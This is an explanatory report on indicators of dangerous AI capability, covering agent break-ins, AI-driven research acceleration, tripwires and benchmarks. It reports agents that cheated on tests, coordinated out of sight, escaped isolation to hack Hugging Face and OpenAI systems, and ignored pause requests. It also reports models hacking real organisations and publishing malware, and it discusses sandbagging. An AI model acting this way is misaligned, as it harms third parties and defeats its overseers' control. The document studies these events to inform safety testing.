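No human hacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat.

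Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had set up, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

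The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. A model OpenAI built only for internal research did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

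The attack depended on the agents' ability to find previously unknown security flaws, keep going for days, and divide the work among themselves. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, however long it ran. But they could not tell how much of the cooperation helped and how much was a distraction.

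The agents also had many weaknesses. They got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and crashed some of their own machines. They too readily followed instructions from other agents. One hesitated because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

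The agents' worst mistake was about the purpose of the operation. Most of them already had the answers they needed to pass, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores. This poor judgement about what was worth doing did not make the agents any less capable of carrying out the attack.

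### Which measurements gave warning

About three months before the Hugging Face attack, AISI's ranges showed that models could carry out long attacks. But AISI had told the models to attack, so its results could not show whether agents would attack a real company without being asked. Even specialists did not expect the Hugging Face attack, which one of the three outside investigators calls a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

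OpenAI had a more specific warning in late May, when one of its own teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the testing. In early July, the agents' activity brought down a piece of shared software. OpenAI's security staff repaired it and let the tests resume, and the people leading the response did not know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

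These signs were records of what agents had done on the same computers where the attack later began, not scores on tests of hacking ability. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it had not been running on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the current version of the system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

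Several other measurements made models look safe for too long. Models that could finish a complete attack scored about the same on easier puzzles as models that could not. A faster estimate replaced AISI's eight-month doubling time after only three months, and newer models soon exceeded that estimate too. Tests of a single agent could not show what hundreds would do together. On July 21, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, AISI published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. The finding would have been more useful a month earlier, because an attempt to cheat had led the agents to Hugging Face.

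### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models' hacking abilities are. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", its first model to be released at that level, though only as a precaution. A model rated High could remove a bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

The level above High is "Critical". On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It confirmed the rating in September, about seven months after the first High rating. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company released the model with stronger protections against misuse.

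OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face, even though the agents found and exploited unknown flaws without human guidance. The ratings may still have been correct, because the definition of Critical refers to many well-protected systems and it took hundreds of agents to get into this one. But the break-in shows that models not rated Critical can still break into a real company.

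It is also unclear how Astra's rating fits with Irregular's finding that the model failed against fully hardened targets. "Well-protected" may be a lower standard than "fully hardened", or OpenAI may have given the model better tools.

Some people suspect that developers exaggerate these dangers. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing over $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the sceptical reply that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but not to think it harmless, since GPT-5.5 could also complete AISI's 32-step attack.

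Ratings also matter less once similar models are available without safeguards. AISI found that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leaders at hacking. If that gap had stayed the same, a downloadable model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that the gap might not predict how soon others could match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. A joint British and American assessment in July found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models.

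### Ability or a badly run test

A common reply is that these incidents showed bad testing more than dangerous ability. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. OpenAI admits that it left out many of the safeguards its customers' models have. After the break-in, it built a test to measure how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems while working on ExploitGym. That rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

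Other incidents fit this reply better. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. Mythos 5 also published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. The models were skilled enough to hack real targets, but they either failed to recognise where the test ended or carried on anyway. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions that Meta also admitted its AI systems had gone out of control. At AISI, agents in a routine test acted against real people and organisations.

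But a mistake in a test does little harm if the model can't take advantage of it. AISI says that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. Agents running on one of those models would almost certainly not have escaped from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had also checked the isolated computers the agents ran on, but the agents got out by exploiting flaws nobody had known about. Better monitoring could have stopped them in time without making them any less capable.

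The reply is even weaker for misuse, because attackers choose their own set-up. The hackers in the 2025 campaign intended to break in, and Claude was able to do most of the work without anyone misconfiguring a test.

The behaviour does not depend on a mistake in the set-up either. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that a target relies on. Astra was also better at hacking than the earlier models.

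## AI research: writing code and speeding up discovery

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He thought it could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky later used the term *seed AI* for a program built to understand and rewrite itself, which could start below human level and improve from there. The popular version of these ideas treated the ability to write programs as a simple danger sign, on the assumption that a program with this ability would improve itself without limit.

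Good's argument depends on much more than programming. The machine he imagined was better than people at everything, so it could also decide which design to try and tell whether the design worked. Today's language models can't improve much by editing their own code, because their abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers set during training, and the code that runs them is fairly short. To get better, a model has to help build a successor, which takes ideas, experiments and a great deal of computing power. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems designing and building their own successors without human help.

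### How much of the work AI does

AI has passed the marker in its literal sense. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over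 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic made these measurements itself, with Claude's help. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, describes the method. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level. Another Claude model judged whether Claude had succeeded at programming tasks. On the most open-ended ones, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Because the judge is also a Claude model, it might miss the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

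The percentage also depends on how the measurer divides the work into tasks. Epoch AI has published a list of over sixty tasks in AI research, which it calls a first attempt, and has asked readers to point out any it missed. If every task counted equally, splitting programming into twenty tasks and leaving "decide what to study" as one would make research look highly automated.

### Amdahl's law

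A company can automate most of its programming and still make new discoveries only slightly faster. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose coding is 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the time it used to, so it is about 1.6 times faster. This table shows what happens when the other 60% of the work speeds up too.

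| Coding | Other work | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | No faster | 1.6 times faster |
| 100 times faster | No faster | 1.7 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 1.3 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 3 times faster | 4.2 times faster |

Once coding is ten times faster, improving it further hardly speeds up AI research. A modest improvement in the other research tasks would help a great deal, just as improving the weakest step helps most in a chain of actions.

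Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer helps, but when Anthropic tested it on old code changes, it caught only about a third of the bugs that had caused failures of the Claude website.

Amdahl's law describes speeding up a fixed amount of work, but some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not make the next model arrive four years sooner. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

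The same gap exists in software outside AI companies. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Releasing a program takes decisions and testing as well as code, and people download it only if they want it.

### Choosing problems and judging results

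Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

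Agents have also designed their own experiments. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But the agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the researchers, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

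Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, relied on human judges instead. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may judge an approach that differs from their own too harshly. Still, the agents' engineering was good enough to produce a complete result, so they more likely fell short in deciding what to do or in recognising what the results showed.

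Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months suggests that the models' judgement is improving. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than its users, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of moment apart would make many good decisions worse while improving some bad ones.

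### Computing power

Even a researcher with excellent ideas has to test them, and tests of AI training methods need a lot of computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt to show how much this matters:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI quadruples labour and computing power stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times faster. Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles.

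The formula helps explain why employees report much larger gains than their company achieves. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of the company's best unreleased model put the figure at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If labour had really grown twelvefold, the formula predicts that progress would be almost four times faster, even without more computing power.

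The answers are probably too high. In May, METR (2026) objected to an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because it was small and partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also regards the October answers, which came from informal polls on the company's chat system, as very weak evidence.

### Whether progress has doubled

Faster research does no direct harm, but it leaves less time to react to danger. If a danger would have appeared two years after its warning sign, doubling the pace of research would shorten the gap to one year. Anthropic therefore treats AI doubling the company's rate of progress as an early warning threshold.

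In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the document. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

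METR, an outside evaluator, published a higher estimate in November. It spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This table shows how much the estimate depends on the method, using figures from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

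| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Benchmarks including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

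The benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate is very uncertain. Tadepalli objects that the estimate leaves out the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more computing power, and he calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%.

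The disagreement affects whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. If AI accounts for less than half, the figure is below 1.5. The extra computing power could also be counted as an effect of AI, since Anthropic would have had less use for it otherwise. But progress that depends on computing power cannot speed up as freely as progress that depends only on software, because computing power costs money and takes time to build.

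METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the early warning threshold by mid-July, and agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thinks the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

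Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

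### Whether the bottlenecks are closing

Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be just another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. It adds that AI advances mostly through small improvements, which need less inspiration than people suppose. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and is not confident in that conclusion.

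Others in the field also expect rapid automation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The think tank IFP thinks the letter implies that the companies are close to fully automating this research. In a September paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others mentioned tentative projections that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

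That month OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. The announcement is therefore good evidence that AI can carry out longer pieces of research, but little evidence about whether it can choose them. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

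Some forecasts extend the rise in Anthropic's automation index. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's calculation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as those Claude took over first. But forecasts of slow change have done badly too. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

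A doubled pace is very different from the explosion Good imagined. Suppose each new generation of models takes 12 months to develop. If AI doubles the speed of research once, every later generation takes six months. If every generation doubles the speed again and none needs more work than the last, development times fall to six months, then three, then one and a half. Any number of generations would fit into two years. But if each generation also needs twice as much work as the one before, the time stays at 12 months. And if people must do 60% of the original work at their usual speed, no generation can take less than about seven months.

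Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by tracking how the pace of progress changes as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic plans to keep publishing its automation index. If the share of work that Claude leads rose from 26% to 60% while progress stayed at about twice its old pace, the remaining human work or the supply of computing power would probably be the limit. If the pace rose to three or four times its old level without a matching rise in computing power for experiments, the bottlenecks would be easing. Outsiders would need the figures for computing power to make this comparison. Repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues with newer models and more papers would test judgement more directly, especially if the agents had to choose the research questions themselves.

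## Choosing indicators of threat capacity

The most useful measurement has differed by case. In hacking it was complete simulated attacks, in biology it was a laboratory trial, and for the Hugging Face break-in it was records of how agents had behaved beforehand. Anyone judging a new model has to choose among such indicators before knowing which one will matter.

| Indicator | What it measures | How early it can warn | Cost | How an uneven profile can mislead |
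|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | One skill | Very early, often long before harm is possible | Low | A high score hides a weak step elsewhere |
| Test of the bottleneck | The step that limits the whole task | Shortly before a system can finish the task | Low, once someone has found the bottleneck | The model's bottleneck may differ from a person's |
| End-to-end test | Whether a system can finish a realistic task | About when the ability arrives | Moderate in software, high in a laboratory | One failed step hides skill at later steps |
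| Uplift trial | What a model adds to people's results | Late, often after newer models are out | High | Beginners' results don't carry over to experts |
| Incident report | What systems have done outside planned tests | Late, though small incidents may precede large ones | Low to collect, but someone may already have suffered | Clumsy attempts look harmless until the missing skill arrives |
| Profile of floor and peaks | Levels across many abilities | Possibly early | High, because each ability needs a test and human scores | The list may omit abilities that people lack |

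The best indicator depends partly on the harm. A full run at AISI's 32-step attack costs $85 or less, so testers can afford to test every new model end to end. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks, and newer models were released before its results were. In biology, testers therefore need component tests to notice a change early and trials to find out whether it matters.

Profiles are the least tried of the six. Morris and colleagues suggest recording how the jaggedness index changes between one model and the next,

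Δ*J* = *J* of the new model − *J* of the old model,

and treating a large change as a possible warning. Whether *J* goes up or down is no guide to the danger, though. If a model that was good at nine steps of an attack becomes good at the tenth, its profile gets smoother and *J* falls. If it becomes superhuman at finding software flaws, *J* probably rises. A large change is mainly a reason to find out which ability moved. Morris and colleagues also want to know which peaks are rising fastest, so that power companies and banks, for example, could prepare before AI gets very good at finding flaws in their software. They have not tested whether any of these measures predicts harm.

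### Artificial canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a more systematic way to choose canaries like Etzioni's. Researchers ask experts what AI systems can't yet do and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw a *causal graph*, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and any milestone that is the only way to reach an important later one.

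Cremer and Whittlestone use election manipulation as one illustration. Researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns, who might report that voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Language specialists would then map the milestones on the way to a convincing bot. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that one canary might be sentiment analysis, which means identifying the feelings a text expresses. In the persuasion experiments of 2026, the AI's lead depended on writing more and faster than people, which suggests that the milestones should also have included producing relevant claims quickly.

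Their other illustration is an AI system that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. They took the limitations from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves. The result, which they call far from definitive, gave three canaries.

| Canary | What it involves | What it should help to unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding | Representing the parts of an input separately and abstractly | Grammar, mathematics, forming concepts, flexible memory |
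| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge, recognising it and reusing it | Learning continually, revising old interpretations |
| Positing unobservables | Using ideas that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

Progress since then does not fit the last row well. GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, so it seems to have learned a good deal about cause and effect in the game without first becoming reliable at recognizing number and intention in pictures.

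The first row is harder to check because nobody has an agreed test for whether a model represents things "separately and abstractly", so people could argue indefinitely about whether models had reached this canary milestone. Models became excellent at mathematics, while GPT-5.6 Sol still needed outside software to keep its reasoning from one move to the next. That is compatible with the map, because a canary milestone can make one ability possible years before another.

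Part of the problem is where the arrows come from. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend including developmental psychologists and evolutionary biologists, who know the order in which abilities develop in children and animals. Their knowledge is a good source of ideas, but using it to set the order for AI brings back the bundling assumption. The chance of an error also grows with each arrow in a path. If each of four arrows has an 80% chance of holding for AI, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is only 41%.

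The appearance of a canary is still a good reason to look for the abilities that might follow, but its absence is reassuring only if no other path leads to the danger. Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low bar for calling something a canary, because they think watching a few unnecessary milestones is better than missing an important one. They also admit that a good map of what AI lacks could help developers decide what to build next.

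### Tripwires

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) starts from particular harms instead of general progress. It defines *tripwires* as abilities that would make strong safeguards necessary. Tripwires are used in *if-then commitments*, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are missing.

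Karnofsky looks for abilities that might arrive soon and that testers could recognise. There must be a plausible way for the ability to cause harm, and the safeguards must be hard enough to need preparation. The damage must also be very large, which he takes to mean a substantial chance of more than $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. He proposes six tripwires:

- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
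- greatly improving the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources
- raising such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the same effect
- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up.

Several of these indicators specify who the user is and what he already has. The non-expert, for instance, has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money. The tester then knows which abilities the model has to supply, whereas a marker such as "expert knowledge of virology" does not specify them.

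Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For the first tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. One precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory challenged new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. For persuasion, experts would try to use AI to change votes at a lower cost per vote than television advertising or canvassing.

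Limit evals are slow and expensive, so testers also need cheaper tests, which can measure any skill a model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that fails a cheaper test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may still lack it. Karnofsky thinks that if a model passes the limit eval, people should assume a strong possibility that it has the ability, since no better practical test remains.

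The weak point is the claim that a skill is needed, because a jagged model may pass the limit eval without using that skill. Karnofsky himself treats AI research ability as an early indicator of research ability in general, but his reasons are better than an appeal to how people learn. Developers work hardest on AI research, its experiments give quick results, and little of it is physical. These factors also help explain why AI abilities are uneven. A specialised biology model could still get ahead of this indicator, and he notes that such tools might need their own tripwires.

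Karnofsky presents the list as a starting point and leaves many objections unanswered. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

A test can be good at showing that a danger is absent but poor at showing that it is present, or the reverse. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. This table shows how hypothetical pass rates would change that estimate.

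| Test | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test of a needed skill | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| The same test, badly elicited | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| The same test, once nearly all models pass | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Limit eval | 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |

A quick test is useful only when a model fails it. Poor elicitation makes a failure much less informative, and once harmless models pass as easily as dangerous ones, the result no longer helps tell them apart. Something like this has happened in biology. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity".

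Strong evidence that a model can't do something also requires many failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to finish AISI's 32-step attack in all ten runs, but a model with a 26% chance of finishing each run would do the same about one time in twenty.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) distinguishes three arguments that a model is safe. The inability argument is that the model lacks dangerous abilities. The control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had those abilities, and the alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. An inability argument based on one missing skill is sound only if the skill is necessary for causing harm, the testers have elicited it well, and it will not improve much before the next test.

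A skill is necessary for a harm only if every route to the harm requires it and nobody else can supply it. Few mental skills are likely to meet both conditions. Access to something external, such as a password, is sometimes a better candidate.

Elicitation goes wrong even at companies that take testing seriously. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have underestimated the model's abilities by much. Future models might also do badly on purpose to hide what they can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and better tools and prompts would not fix that.

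The last condition is about time. Anthropic's early policy called for a safety margin to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. The company later admitted that it couldn't confidently predict with its methods whether a test left such a margin. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks models can do would grow about 2.4-fold in that time, so even a well-tested inability may last only until the next model.

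### FUSE

When a model has too much dangerous knowledge for anyone to argue that it is incapable of harm, its safety depends on whether it reveals that knowledge. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both knowledge and safeguards in 12 commercial models, mainly on chemistry and biology.

The researchers tested three stages of misuse. For knowledge, each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions. The researchers used the same kind of formula as Li and colleagues to estimate each model's ability from its answers, adjusting for the one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. For defence, another AI tried to persuade the model to help with something harmful in 298 scenarios, over five rounds in each. For harm, the model answered 200 open questions, and an AI judge scored how complete and usable its answers were.

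Jin and colleagues keep these results separate, because adding an ability level to a refusal rate would be meaningless. They do combine two numbers from the harm stage. If *r* is the share of questions that get no usable reply and *h* is the average severity of the usable replies, expected harm is (1 − *r*) × *h*.

| Model | Knowledge questions right | Defence (0–100) | No usable reply | Severity of replies (0–100) | Expected harm |
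|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 77% | 89.9 | 14.0% | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 60.2 | 1.0% | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 |

A knowledge test alone would have rated Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 about equal, although they are 30 points apart on defence. GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same expected harm, but GPT-3.5 Turbo answers everything less usefully, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro withholds more and gives more usable answers. A regulator who saw only expected harm would miss this difference.

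The profile reflects the service around a model as well as the model itself. Claude Opus 4.8 openly refused only 1% of the harm questions, but another 17% came back empty, probably because separate filtering software blocked the replies. If those questions had received typical answers, its expected harm would have risen from 63.9, the third lowest of the twelve models, to 77.2, the highest. If someone stole the model without the filter, its expected harm would be closer to 77.2.

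The AI judge ranked responses in roughly the same order as three human experts did, but its scores averaged 24 points higher than theirs for defence and 18 higher for harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to compare models, not to measure absolute danger. Only 304 of the knowledge questions concern specific hazards, and the rest test general science.

FUSE also leaves out long autonomous tasks and all physical work. A model that refuses every harmful request in a conversation could still break into a company while trying to finish a permitted task, as OpenAI's agents did. The profile is useful for comparing how much dangerous advice users can get from commercial chatbots, but assessing loss of control would require other tests alongside it.

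### A worked example: fifty pizzas

The following example combines these ideas, using invented figures. An office has an AI assistant with its own email account and web browser. The manager wants to know whether it could get fifty pizzas delivered at the company's expense without her approval.

She first lists the steps, which are placing the order, arranging payment and letting the driver into the building. Then she looks for different ways of doing them. The assistant could use a restaurant's website, where the company's card is already saved, or email a caterer that sends invoices. It could also tell a colleague that the manager has approved the order and ask him to place it.

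| Route | Who supplies the abilities | Order placed | Payment arranged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | The assistant, using the saved card | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Email | The assistant and the caterer's staff | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Colleague | The assistant persuades, the colleague orders | 20% | 95% | 19% |

Whichever route works, the receptionist has to let the driver in, which she does 90% of the time. If the assistant tries all three routes and they succeed or fail independently up to that point, its chance of success is

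0.9 × (1 − 0.905 × 0.70 × 0.81) ≈ 44%.

If the manager had considered only the website, she would have got about 9%. The assistant does badly there because it often clicks in the wrong place, but the other routes don't require clicking. A test of clicking would be cheap but miss most of the risk, so she chooses an end-to-end test of the email route, with a caterer who has agreed to stop before cooking anything.

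Before the test, she decides what the results will mean. If the chance of success is at least 5%, the finance department will have to approve every order. Two successes in the first five runs would be enough to trigger this rule, because an assistant with a success rate below 5% would manage that at most about 2% of the time. To rule out a 5% success rate with similar confidence, she would need 59 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to this route, with the tools and instructions she gave the assistant.

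Suppose the assistant succeeds twice, and the caterer agrees to accept only orders with a finance department number. That cuts the email route from 30% to 2%, but the overall chance is still 25%, so the verdict doesn't change. Even if she cut all three routes to 2%, the total would be just over 5%. She also has to repeat the website test whenever the assistant is updated. If a new version could place 80% of website orders, the overall chance would rise from 25% to 73%.

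If she is worried instead about a prankster on the staff, she needs to know how much the assistant adds to what he can already do. He has a phone and a company card, so he could order the pizzas himself, and the assistant would save him a few minutes at most, even if it succeeded every time on its own. To measure the added risk, she would have to compare people who have the assistant with people who don't.

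### How companies set thresholds

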